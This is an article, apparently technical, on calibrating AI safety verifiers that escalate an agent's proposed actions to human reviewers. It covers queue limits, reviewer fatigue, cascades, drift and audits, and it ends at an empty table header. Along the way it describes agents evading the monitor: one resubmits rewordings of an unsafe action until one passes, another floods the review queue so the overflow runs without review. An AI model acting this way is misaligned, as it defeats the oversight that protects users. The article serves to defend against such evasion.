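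When the review budget is fixed first, it determines how wide the escalated band can be and therefore the cutoff for acceptance. The calibration data then determine only which α_unsafe the operator can claim for that cutoff. If k of the n unsafe calibration items fall below the cutoff, the smallest α_unsafe the operator can claim is (k + 1)/(n + 1). Suppose the true miss rate at the cutoff is 6% and there are 200 unsafe calibration items. On average 12 fall below the cutoff, but in about one calibration set in seven, 8 or fewer do. The operator would then claim an α_unsafe of 4.5% or less for a system that misses 6% of unsafe items.

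Comparing alternatives makes this worse. An operator who tries several verifier prompts and keeps the one with the smallest α_unsafe may be picking a prompt whose calibration result was low by chance.

The simplest remedy is to split the labelled data, choose α on one part and compute the final thresholds on the other. The guarantee then holds fully because α was chosen without using the second part. But computing the thresholds on 100 unsafe items instead of 200 raises the standard deviation of the miss rate from about 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points, and the final queue may be somewhat longer or shorter than planned.

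Another remedy is a bound that holds for every α at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, the true miss rate at every cutoff is at most the observed rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/2n), so the operator can choose any cutoff after looking at the data. With δ = 10%, the margin is 7.6 points for 200 unsafe items and 2.4 points for 2,000, so 200 items are too few to support a 5% limit under this bound. The fixed-sequence test described earlier is less strict and, at the same δ, would allow a 5% limit if no more than 5 of the 200 items fell below the cutoff.

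An operator who can't change the staffing may prefer to set the cutoff from the budget and unlabelled traffic alone, then use all 200 labelled items to estimate the cutoff's miss rate. If 12 fall below the cutoff, the 95% upper bound is about 9.5%. The bound is valid because the labelled items weren't used to choose the cutoff, but the operator has to accept whatever bound results.

### When the queue is full

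Even with a well-chosen α, the system will escalate more cases than reviewers can handle on some days. It needs a rule for the overflow, and each obvious rule has a drawback. Suppose 28 cases are left over and 7% of them are unsafe, as in the rest of the queue.

| Rule for the overflow | Result | Limit that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 28 actions wait until the next day | Any limit on delay |
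| Reject | About 26 more safe actions blocked | False alarms rise from 2% to 2.3% of safe actions |
| Accept | About 2 more unsafe actions run, on top of the 10 already missed | Misses rise from 5% to 6% of unsafe actions |

At the usual losses, accepting all 28 cases gives a total loss of about 20, and rejecting them all gives about 26. Reviewing them in two hours of overtime gives 8.4, if reviewers are accurate. If overtime isn't possible, accepting the cases with p below 9% and rejecting the rest gives a lower loss than treating all 28 alike. Raising α_unsafe on busy days is similar to accepting the overflow, but it accepts the actions with the lowest p instead of those that arrived last.

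Accepting the overflow creates a loophole, so the small difference in cost between accepting and rejecting shouldn't decide which to use. A faulty or hijacked agent could fill the queue by proposing thousands of ambiguous actions, and every further one would then run without review. Rejecting is a safer default for actions that are hard to undo. Holding cases works when delay does little harm and the overload is temporary. If the overload is permanent, the backlog eventually forces the operator to reject or accept cases anyway, so each held case needs a time limit and a default decision.

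### Which cases to review first

When reviewers can't get to every case, set size is a poor way to decide which to review first. With two labels, every ambiguous set contains both, so all the cases tie. With more labels, ranking by size would put a set containing "harmless" and three minor violations ahead of {harmless, severe violation}, although a mistake about the second could do far more damage.

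A better measure is the expected harm that a review prevents per minute of the reviewer's time. Without a review, the system would make the cheaper of its two automatic decisions, so for a reviewer who is always right the measure is

smaller of p × C_miss and (1 − p) × C_false alarm, divided by the minutes the review takes

These five invented actions all have the prediction set {safe, unsafe}:

| Proposed action | p | Cost of miss | Cost of false alarm | Harm prevented | Minutes | Per minute |
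|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a new supplier | 8% | 100 | 5 | 4.6 | 15 | 0.31 |
| Changing a server setting | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.23 |
| Sending a file to a customer | 8% | 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Deleting old logs | 40% | 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Running a long script | 50% | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.03 |

The script comes last in the queue, even though the verifier's output is most uncertain for it. Blocking it has an expected loss of only 0.5, and reviewing it takes 6 minutes longer than reviewing the server setting, the file and the logs combined. Cases like this could wait forever under a strict priority order, which is another reason for a time limit.

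Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general version of this principle. If a person can take only a fixed share of the cases, the best policy gives them the cases where their expected advantage over the model is greatest, even if they are better than the model at every case. This is equivalent to setting a fixed "shadow price" per case for the person's time and sending them a case only if their advantage exceeds that price. Their result is for a limit on cases rather than minutes, but the same reasoning with a per-minute price gives the ranking in the table.

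The right penalty for using each decision maker isn't known in advance, so Wu and colleagues approximate it with a running count for each one, called a virtual queue. The count rises when the decision maker gets more than its target share of cases and falls when it gets less. Suppose people should take 10% of cases, both counts start at zero, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of the count. After one case goes to a person, the next goes to a person only if they have a 45-point advantage in accuracy over the model. Each case the model takes then lowers this requirement by 10 points.

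Tests of the method covered images, bank records and multiple-choice questions, including one task where a human annotator and a neural network divided noisy photographs between them. The method made fewer errors than random assignment at every division of work tested. With tissue images split equally between two classifiers, its error rate was about 23% on data from a hospital that neither had trained on. A benchmark that learned each classifier's strengths from all the test data, with no limit on workload, reached 16%. Assigning cases in batches of 100 gave a small improvement on the bank records because the system could compare cases before assigning them, but every case had to wait for its batch. The method also learns from the true answer to each case immediately after the decision, and that answer is rarely available for actions a safety check accepts.

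### Cutoffs that respond to the backlog

A fixed α produces the same escalated band whether the queue is empty or holds 500 cases. Research on "learning to defer", which studies when a model should hand a decision to a person, has begun to take the queue into account. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study the moderation of social media posts. They cite Facebook figures of 60 billion posts and about 15,000 reviewers, which is about 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

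They give two objections to the usual pair of fixed cutoffs. First, reviewing the posts nearest the boundary isn't always the best use of a reviewer's time. Suppose half the posts of one type do harm of 1 and half bring a benefit of 1. The average is exactly on the boundary, and reviewing a post prevents an expected loss of 0.5. In another type, 20% of posts do harm of 10 and 80% bring a benefit of 1. The average is clearly harmful, so the platform would remove them all without review, but reviewing a post prevents an expected loss of 0.8 because the good ones are kept. Second, fixed cutoffs don't adjust when posts surge or reviewers go home.

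Their algorithm, BACID, works as follows when it knows how harmful each type of post tends to be:

1. For each new post, compute the expected loss from the better automatic decision over the time people will be looking at the post.
2. Count the posts of the same type already waiting for review.
3. Send the post to review if a weighted version of the loss is larger than the count.
4. When a reviewer is free, choose the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how hard the type is to review.

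With a weight of 1, a post with an expected loss of 8 joins the review queue if fewer than 8 similar posts are waiting. Compared with fixed cutoffs, this rule sends more posts to reviewers on quiet days and fewer on busy days.

Lykouris and Weng compare policies by regret, the extra loss relative to an ideal benchmark with the same review capacity. For policies that use only the model or only people, average regret can grow in proportion to how long posts stay relevant. For BACID, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so quadrupling the time doubles the bound. They prove that no deterministic policy can improve on this rate. In their simulations, BACID did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

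The problem is harder when the system must learn how harmful each type of post is while it runs, because only reviewed posts get a reliable label. The learning version of BACID reserves a place in the queue for one post at a time whose label would help with later decisions, and reviewers take that post first. Another version groups posts by how long they take to review, because a separate queue for every type of post would waste capacity, just as a separate queue for every reviewer would.

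On a platform, a post can stay online while it awaits review, so a long queue gives it more time to do harm. A verifier holds an action until someone decides, so a long queue mostly delays legitimate work. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) uses a model closer to the verifier's case, in which every query in the queue has a holding cost for each round it waits. Its system answers questions with a language model or sends them to an expert, and it doesn't need a calibration set because it learns from the experts' answers.

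The best policy provably escalates an answer when its chance of being correct is below a threshold, and in experiments the threshold falls as the backlog grows. The experiments use a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the expert finishes a query in 35% of rounds. With these values, the highest possible threshold is about 69%, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right is never worth escalating, even when the queue is empty. If the expert always finished within the round, the highest threshold would be 75%.

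The algorithm, KL-PBD, has to learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence. It uses a lower confidence bound, which stays low until there are enough reviews to justify a higher one, so the system escalates more at the start, when there are few reviews. Using the observed average instead could make an early error permanent. Suppose the model is right half the time at some level, but the expert finds its first two answers correct. The observed accuracy is 100%, so the system accepts every later answer at that level, and no expert sees the wrong answers that would correct the estimate.

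Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD with small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. This agreement rate was almost useless on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. A policy that treated the agreement rate as a true probability did reasonably well on mathematics, but had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of KL-PBD on the medical questions.

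Neither system gives a conformal guarantee. Their proofs bound total cost relative to an ideal policy, which doesn't guarantee a miss rate under 5%, for example. Both also assume that reviewers are always right. But an operator can adjust escalation to the backlog and still keep a fixed limit on misses by moving only the upper edge of the escalation band. When the queue is long, the system keeps the calibrated cutoff for acceptance and rejects more of the suspicious actions it would normally escalate, which causes more false alarms.

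### Reviewers who differ and reviewers who tire

So far we have treated reviewers as interchangeable. When some are better at certain cases, giving each case to the best available reviewer as it arrives can lower overall accuracy. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case. Ana would be right about a payment 95% of the time and about a script 90% of the time, while Ben would be right 90% and 60% of the time. If the payment arrives first, it goes to Ana and the script goes to Ben, for an average accuracy of 77.5%. Giving the payment to Ben and the script to Ana raises the average to 90%.

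Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assign cases in batches. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then finds the assignment with the lowest total expected loss from errors, subject to a limit on how many cases each analyst receives. Training the analyst model requires only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what a company would normally have on record.

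They tested the system, DeCCaF, on synthetic applications for bank accounts, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier each decided about a tenth of them. These are the average costs of mistakes per 100 flagged applications in two of the six scenarios, with a missed fraud costing 1 and a false alarm 0.057:

| Method | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
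|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Best available analyst, one case at a time | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced misclassification cost by an average of 8.4% across their scenarios. This advantage depends on predicting who will be right. In the scenarios where false alarms carried the lowest penalty, the model ranked the analysts' likelihood of being correct worse than random guessing would, and in one of them DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. The analysts were simulated, so the predictions might be better or worse with real ones.

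They also point out that giving the best analyst the hardest cases raises that analyst's error rate, which may look bad in a performance review. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides fresh data on how each analyst decides.

Reviewers' accuracy can also fall during a shift. Ten reviewers sharing 844 cases a day would each decide about 84. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests than at the start. If reviewers get worse as they work, a longer queue lowers their average accuracy even when they finish it on time.

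*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system trained to account for human fatigue. It decides whether a person or an AI classifier should label each image, based on the image and on how many the person has already labelled in the session. The simulated person's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. On one set of everyday photographs, the person's accuracy started at 70–90% and could fall to 40–50%, while the classifier's stayed at 65%. A fresh person was therefore usually the better choice, and a tired one was worth asking only about images the classifier was likely to get wrong.

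The researchers measured average accuracy over all possible divisions of work between the person and the classifier.

| Images | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photographs that evoke emotions | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Microscope images of collagen | 86.1 | 84.6 |

The gains are modest, though they were larger when people tired quickly. On the everyday photographs, with fatigue patterns the system hadn't specifically trained on, it beat the best earlier method by about 2.5 points for people who stayed accurate and by over 4 points for people who tired.

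Zhang and colleagues ran one simulation with published data on radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but they tested no real reviewers. In their model, every case is equally tiring and reviewers don't recover until the next session, so the model can't show whether a 15-minute break would work better than changing the assignments. An operator can check for fatigue by spreading the known unsafe test cases over the day.

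### A stronger model before the human

An operator can add a stronger model between the verifier and the reviewers, as in Jung and colleagues' chain of judges. This model can shrink the queue considerably by settling the cases that need only a better reading of the same evidence, but its mistakes also count towards the miss rate.

An operator can keep the overall bound by dividing α_unsafe between the two models. Suppose the verifier gets 4% and the stronger model 1%, each with a threshold calibrated on all the unsafe calibration items. An unsafe action can run without review only if one of the two drops "unsafe" from its set, so the chance of this is at most 4% + 1% = 5%. The 1% share requires at least 99 unsafe items. Here is how the daily example might look, with invented results for the stronger model:

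| | Escalated by the verifier | Accepted by the stronger model | Rejected by the stronger model | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 62 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Safe | 868 | 600 | 8 | 260 |
| All | 930 | 602 | 48 | 280 |

The two models together miss 10 unsafe actions, the same as before, but people review 280 cases instead of 844. At 4 minutes each, that is work for 3.1 reviewers. The remaining cases are likely to be harder, though, and if they take 8 minutes each, the operator needs twice as many reviewers. The stronger model also reduces the effect of reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers approve 20% of the unsafe actions they see, 4 get through instead of 12.

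Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested a cascade on multiple-choice questions that runs from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to a larger model with 8 billion, and then to a human. After the small model answers, one of the two models judges whether the answer is correct, and the system uses 100 labelled examples to convert that model's probability of "yes" into a confidence score. If the score is too low, the larger model answers the question itself.

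Checking an answer takes the larger model much less compute than writing one. The researchers measure compute as the model's size times the number of tokens (pieces of text), counting each token written as five tokens read. Suppose a question has 500 tokens, an answer has 300, and the larger model is eight times the size of the small one. The small model's answer takes 1 × (500 + 1,500) = 2,000 units of compute, and the larger model's takes 16,000. To check an answer, the larger model reads the question and answer and writes one token, which takes 8 × (800 + 5) = 6,440 units, ignoring the extra text in the checking prompt. The small model's answer and the check together take 8,440 units, so the cascade uses less compute than having the larger model answer every question if fewer than about 47% of questions need a new answer.

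The table shows how much more accuracy the cascade gained per unit of extra cost than replacing the small model with the larger one, with standard errors.

| Who checks the small model's answer | Easier school science | Harder school science | US medical exams | Indian medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small model | −4% ± 17 | −5% ± 12 | −14% ± 9 | −5% ± 9 |
| The larger model | +118% ± 16 | +38% ± 14 | +6% ± 10 | −4% ± 9 |

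The cascade was clearly worthwhile on school science questions when the larger model did the checking. No method had a clear benefit on the medical questions, and having a small model check its own work didn't help in any of the tests. The models were small even for 2025, so the size of these gains won't carry over to current systems. The cost measure also leaves out prices and delays. In a safety check, a few minutes of a reviewer's time can cost more than thousands of model calls, so the number of cases removed from the queue matters more than the number of tokens saved.

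Fanconi and van der Schaar then added the human stage and let the system adjust its thresholds using the answers to escalated questions. They set a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.1 for asking a human, plus a small penalty for computation. Over 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower total penalty than either model with human backup on three of the four datasets, but showed no clear gain on the US medical exams. They did not count human errors or limit how many questions people receive.

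Their rule for involving a human is not ideal for a review queue because it can send a question to a human before the larger model has tried it. This happens when the confidence score for the small model's answer is highly uncertain because the 100 labelled examples provide little information about scores of that kind. More labelled examples or a second model could settle many of these cases. An operator with a crowded queue should send them to the larger model first, unless the evidence is missing or the safety rule itself is in dispute.

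## Keeping the thresholds valid as data change

The thresholds are valid only while new actions are exchangeable with the calibration items. Several kinds of change in a running system can break exchangeability, and they differ in how much of the old labelled data remains useful.

| Change | Example | Are the old labels still useful? |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | The agent gets access to a database | Only for the kinds of action it already took |
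| New model behind the verifier | A provider updates the model, and its probabilities change | Yes, once the new model has scored the stored actions |
| Different share of unsafe actions | The share rises from 2% to 4% | Yes, with a separate threshold for each label |
| Agent trained on the verifier's verdicts | The agent learns to word deletions so that p is low | Hardly |

An operator can easily miss a model update when another company hosts the model, but correcting the thresholds takes little work. The stored actions keep their true labels, so the operator can score them again with the updated model and recompute the thresholds without new labels.

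Training an agent against the verifier undermines the thresholds most, because rewarding accepted actions favours unsafe ones that the verifier mistakes for safe. A milder form of this problem can occur without training. Suppose α_unsafe is 5%, and an agent drafts ten versions of an unsafe action and submits the one with the lowest p. If each version independently has a 5% chance of acceptance, the submitted one has about a 40% chance.

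People can also reword their requests. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on ordinary prompts to sort them into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. It correctly classified 78.5% of ordinary prompts but only 59.1% of adversarial rewrites.

### A different share of unsafe actions

The class-conditional bound on the miss rate doesn't depend on the share of unsafe actions, as long as the unsafe actions themselves stay similar. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that coverage for each label implies coverage under any change in how common the labels are.

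*Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) tests a change in label proportions using photographs. The calibration data were 10% birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs, while each test batch had two birds and three cats. Calibrating on all labels together could miss the coverage target by a wide margin, but calibrating each label separately met it.

The queue is less robust. This table applies the rates from the daily example to 10,000 actions with different shares of unsafe ones.

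| Share unsafe | Misses a day | Cases escalated | Unsafe share of the queue | Utilisation of ten reviewers | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 844 | 7% | 94% | 5 minutes |
| 4% | 20 | 888 | 14% | 99% | 29 minutes |
| 6% | 30 | 932 | 19% | 104% | Keeps growing |

The verifier misses 5% of unsafe actions in every row, but at 6% the reviewers can no longer keep up.

### Images from new clinics

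New kinds of input can make class-conditional thresholds invalid too. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three clinics and calibrated on 1,000 images. On test images from the same source, the networks were right 97.6% of the time and label coverage met its target. On images from two clinics new to the networks, coverage fell short, although the task and the two labels were the same. They averaged the results over five networks and ten calibration sets for each, so one unlucky calibration set can't explain the failure.

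Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage by raising the threshold, which puts more labels into the sets. It didn't make the networks any better at recognising tumours. In a verifier, the larger sets would mean more escalations.

Mehrtens and colleagues warn that labelling new data everywhere a system is used can take a great deal of work. It takes even more when one label is rare. If 2% of actions are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 unsafe ones, barely more than the minimum of 19 needed for α_unsafe = 5%.

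### The labelling trap

Reviewers label hundreds of escalated cases a day, but a new calibration set built only from those cases would omit every unsafe action that the verifier accepts, because reviewers never see those actions.

Suppose the operator recalibrates the threshold for "unsafe" every week, using only the unsafe actions that reviewers found. In the daily example, reviewers find 60 unsafe actions a day and the verifier accepts another 10. With α_unsafe = 5%, the new threshold removes "unsafe" from the prediction sets of the 5% of escalated unsafe actions that look safest. The verifier then accepts 3 more unsafe actions a day, and the next recalibration uses only the 57 that still reach reviewers. If nothing else changes, after ten rounds the verifier accepts about 34 unsafe actions a day, or 17% of all unsafe actions, although the calibration data indicate a 5% miss rate every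 time.

*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin et al., 2026) studies a similar problem in systems that choose one of several options and observe only the outcome of that choice. In its simulations, coverage of the observed outcomes stayed almost exactly on target. But when the chance of choosing an option could be as low as 0.1%, prediction sets meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only about 42% for the worst-covered option. This bias arises because the system chooses an option more often in some situations than in others, and rarity alone would not cause it. A verifier's data can be biased in the same way, because it escalates some kinds of action more often than others.

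### Auditing automatic decisions

The remedy is to have people check a random sample of automatic decisions and to weight each checked decision by the inverse of its sampling probability. If reviewers audit 1% of acceptances, each audited one counts as 100 acceptances.

In the daily example, a 1% audit covers 88 of the 8,830 accepted actions, which is about a day's work for one reviewer. Ten of the 8,830 are unsafe, so the audit finds one roughly every ten days. Suppose reviewers also audit 10% of rejections. These are the expected results for unsafe actions after ten days:

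| Verifier's decision | Unsafe actions | Share labelled | Unsafe actions found | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 | 1% | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Escalated | 600 | 100% | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Rejected | 1,300 | 10% | 130 | 10 | 1,300 |

The weighted miss rate is 100 in 2,000, or 5%, which is correct. Leaving out the weights would make it appear to be 1 in 731, or 0.14%. The two audits add about 121 reviews a day, so the operator needs an eleventh reviewer.

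The estimate is very rough because it depends on a single accepted action. Finding one unsafe action in ten days is compatible with 0.25 to 56 misses a day (95% confidence interval). There is also a 37% chance of finding none, and even then up to 30 misses a day would be plausible.

Sampling more heavily near the threshold makes better use of the same 88 reviews. Suppose the verifier accepts actions with p below 6%. Each day, 1,000 of these actions have p between 2% and 6%, including 8 unsafe ones. The other 7,830 have p below 2%, including 2 unsafe ones. The last column shows the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses a day after ten days of audits.

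| Audits a day, p from 2% to 6% | Audits a day, p below 2% | Unsafe actions found in ten days | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 37 | 51 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| 60 | 28 | 4.9 | 8.3 |

Putting 60 audits near the threshold finds nearly five times as many unsafe actions as uniform sampling. But it estimates the miss rate less precisely than putting 37 there, because each unsafe action found below 2% then counts as about 280. The split in the middle row is close to the best for estimating the miss rate. An operator who mainly wants examples for improving the verifier might prefer the last row.

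Every group of accepted actions should have a nonzero chance of being sampled for audit. If nobody audits actions with p below 2%, no weighting can reveal a new attack that the verifier classifies as safe with high confidence. Qiao and colleagues use the same kind of weights to correct the bias in their own setting, and their proof requires every option to have a known minimum chance of selection. The error then shrinks with the square root of the product of that chance and the number of rounds.

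### Adjusting α after every label

Instead of recalibrating from time to time, a system can adjust α after every item. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this update:

α_next = α + γ(target − error)

The error is 1 if the last prediction set omitted the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Suppose the target and the current α are both 5%, and γ is 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments. After an error, α falls to 0.05 + 0.005 × (0.05 − 1) = 4.525%, which makes the next sets larger. After a correct set, α instead rises to 5.025%. Undoing one error takes 19 correct sets, so α stays level on average when 5% of sets are wrong.

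The update can't drift away indefinitely. If α falls below zero, every set contains all the labels, so there are no errors and α rises again. If it goes above 1, every set is empty and counts as an error, so α falls. Gibbs and Candès use this to prove that after T items, the observed error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting value. With the numbers above, this is 1.9 percentage points after 10,000 items and 19 points after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of data, with no assumption of exchangeability.

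In a test on stock prices, prediction sets with a fixed α failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed close to its 90% target. The four stocks in the main results are ones on which the fixed version clearly failed, but the adaptive version did well on all 12 stocks the researchers examined.

The guarantee is an average over time, so a system can meet it even if it is too cautious for weeks and then fails badly during an attack. It also covers all labels together, so it doesn't control the miss rate. An operator would need a separate α_unsafe for that, updated only after an unsafe action. At 200 unsafe actions a day, the bound would take 50 days to reach 1.9 points, even if someone labelled them all.

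In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested a similar update on language models that extract information and answer questions. When data changed gradually, the update cut violations of the error target from 60% to 4%. When the system moved abruptly from one dataset to another, the update missed the target in 14 of 16 cases at all seven step sizes, as did a fixed cutoff. The negative result needs checking, because the published formula lowers the confidence cutoff when there are too many errors, which lets more answers through when it should let fewer through.

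Kotte's lower bound on abstention doesn't depend on this formula. If a model is wrong on a share μ of items and at most a share α of its released answers may be wrong, the system has to withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers. If the model is wrong on 24% of items and the limit is 10%, the system has to withhold at least 15.6%, even if it withholds only wrong answers. A large enough drop in a verifier's accuracy therefore forces more escalations, whatever method sets the thresholds.

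### Missing and late labels

Adaptive conformal inference needs the true label of every item. If a binary verifier updates only on escalated cases, it records no errors, because an ambiguous set contains both labels and so always includes the true one. Each reviewed case raises α by 0.025 percentage points, so 844 reviews in a day raise it from 5% to 26%. With a single threshold, α keeps rising until empty sets, which do count as errors, replace the ambiguous ones, and by then the system escalates almost nothing.

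*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the method to settings where only some items receive labels, with a probability that can depend on the input. In the version that *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) presents, the update skips unlabeled items and, for labeled ones, divides the step size by the probability of seeing the label. The average change in α is then the same as if every item were labeled.

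Individual steps can be very large, though. If a 1% audit finds an unsafe acceptance, the step is 100 times larger and α falls from 5% to −42.5%. Every set then contains both labels, so the system escalates every case. Bringing α back to zero takes 1,700 reviewed cases, about two days' work for ten reviewers. Dividing γ by 100 prevents this but makes the system adapt 100 times more slowly.

Skalse and colleagues designed their method for a system that gets no feedback on whether its own decisions were right. For each item, the method randomly either outputs a prediction set or requests the true label. It uses each label to work out how every candidate threshold would have done on that item, and gradually shifts towards the better ones. With T items, it requests labels for a fraction 1/∛T of them, which was about 5% in their tests on safety prompts.

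The method's expected coverage is provably at least β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/∛T, where β is a level the operator chooses, M is the number of candidate thresholds and T is the number of items. For 8,584 prompts and 32 thresholds, the guarantee is 23 points below β, which is too weak for a safety check. With a million items, the gap is 4.7 points and the system requests labels for only 1% of them. Coverage in the tests was higher than the bound. The method's sets were somewhat larger than those of adaptive conformal inference at similar coverage, but adaptive conformal inference had access to every label.

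The proof assumes that the sequence of items is fixed in advance, which rules out an agent that learns from the verifier's decisions. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) allows for an adversary that adapts in this way. But its method requires feedback after every prediction on whether the set contained the true label, and a verifier doesn't get this feedback for the actions it accepts.

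Labels can also arrive late, for example when it takes weeks to investigate whether an accepted payment was fraudulent. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, consider a system that can follow only K pending items at once. The system draws a random time limit for each new item and, if there is room, follows the item until the result arrives or the limit expires. It then weights the results it observes to make up for those it misses.

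If the longest delay is d and there are T items in total, the gap between the long-run error rate and its target shrinks in proportion to (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), compared with d/T for a system that can follow every case. With delays of up to 1,000 items and a million items in total, these factors are 0.032 for K = 1, 0.0024 for K = 7 and 0.001 with no limit. A small team can therefore do nearly as well as a large one, as long as it drops cases at random. If investigators dropped the slowest cases, and those were more often unsafe, the estimated miss rate would be too low.

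### Reweighting for a known change

An operator who knows how the traffic has changed can reweight the old calibration data to match it without collecting new labels. Suppose 80% of calibration items are file operations and 20% are network operations, but the new traffic is half and half. A single threshold that covers 95% of file operations and 70% of network operations covers 90% of the old mix but only 82.5% of the new one.

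Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration item a weight equal to its kind's share of new traffic divided by its share of the calibration data. In this example, a file operation gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a network operation gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The new action gets a weight by the same rule, which counts toward the total but is placed above all the calibration scores. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the coverage guarantee if the weights are correct and the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. The same theorem covers the audit weights, which the operator knows exactly because it chose the sampling probabilities that determine them.

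Reweighting can't help with a kind of action that is absent from the calibration data, because there are no examples to give more weight to. If the agent has just gained access to a database, someone has to label database actions.

When the proportions of the labels change, the weights depend on the label instead of the kind of action, and the operator usually has to estimate them. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports that three ways of estimating such weights recovered the lost coverage. Separate thresholds for each label don't need this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) calls such thresholds "inherently robust to changes in class proportions".

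### What to monitor without labels

Audits find problems slowly, so an operator also needs daily figures that require no labels.

| Quantity | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | More or fewer borderline actions | Unsafe actions that look clearly safe, or two changes that cancel out |
| Empty-set rate | With a distance-based score, actions unlike any known example | With the probability score, nearly everything |
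| Distribution of p | A broad change in the traffic or in the verifier's model | A change in which actions are unsafe at the same p |

In the daily example, the number of escalations varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 28. If the share of unsafe actions doubles from 2% to 4%, the number rises from 844 to 888, which could be mistaken for chance variation on a single day. Averaged over five working days, the same rise would be 3.5 standard deviations and easy to detect.

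For a binary verifier that uses the probability score and produces ambiguous sets, the empty-set rate stays at zero whatever the agent does.

The distribution of p is the most informative of the three, but it can't show how often the verifier is wrong. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu et al., 2026) proves a general version of this limit. Suppose an agent starts proposing 500 actions a day of a new kind, all with p = 1%. They might all be safe, or 50 might be unsafe, and the unlabelled data would look the same. A method without labels can protect against the second case only by escalating safe actions in the first. Methods such as weighted conformal prediction can avoid this limit by making assumptions about the change, but the unlabelled data may not be enough to confirm them.

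*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses labelled data to train a second model to predict where the first will fail, based on signals such as an input's distance from the training data. This could help direct audits to suspicious groups of actions, but the second model also needs examples of those failures.

Changes too small for a standard test to detect can still triple the number of misses. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, used to compare two days' values of p, detects a difference when the share of actions below some value changes by about 1.9 percentage points. If 20 more unsafe actions a day get a p of 1%, that share changes by only 0.2 points, but misses rise from 10 to 30 a day. A uniform 1% audit of acceptances would find about one miss every three days.

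## Escalation in deployed safety checks

Anthropic and OpenAI both place a verifier between a coding agent and the user's computer. Each verifier either allows or blocks an action and has no output for "uncertain". A person usually gets involved only after repeated blocks or when the agent decides to ask.

The table compares these two verifiers with two research systems that are close to deployment. The error rates for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and those for Codex, OpenAI's agent, come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a verifier trained so that it can ask the user a question, and *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) describes a way to estimate whether another verifier's verdict is right.

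| System | Output | What brings in a human | What happens to the item | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
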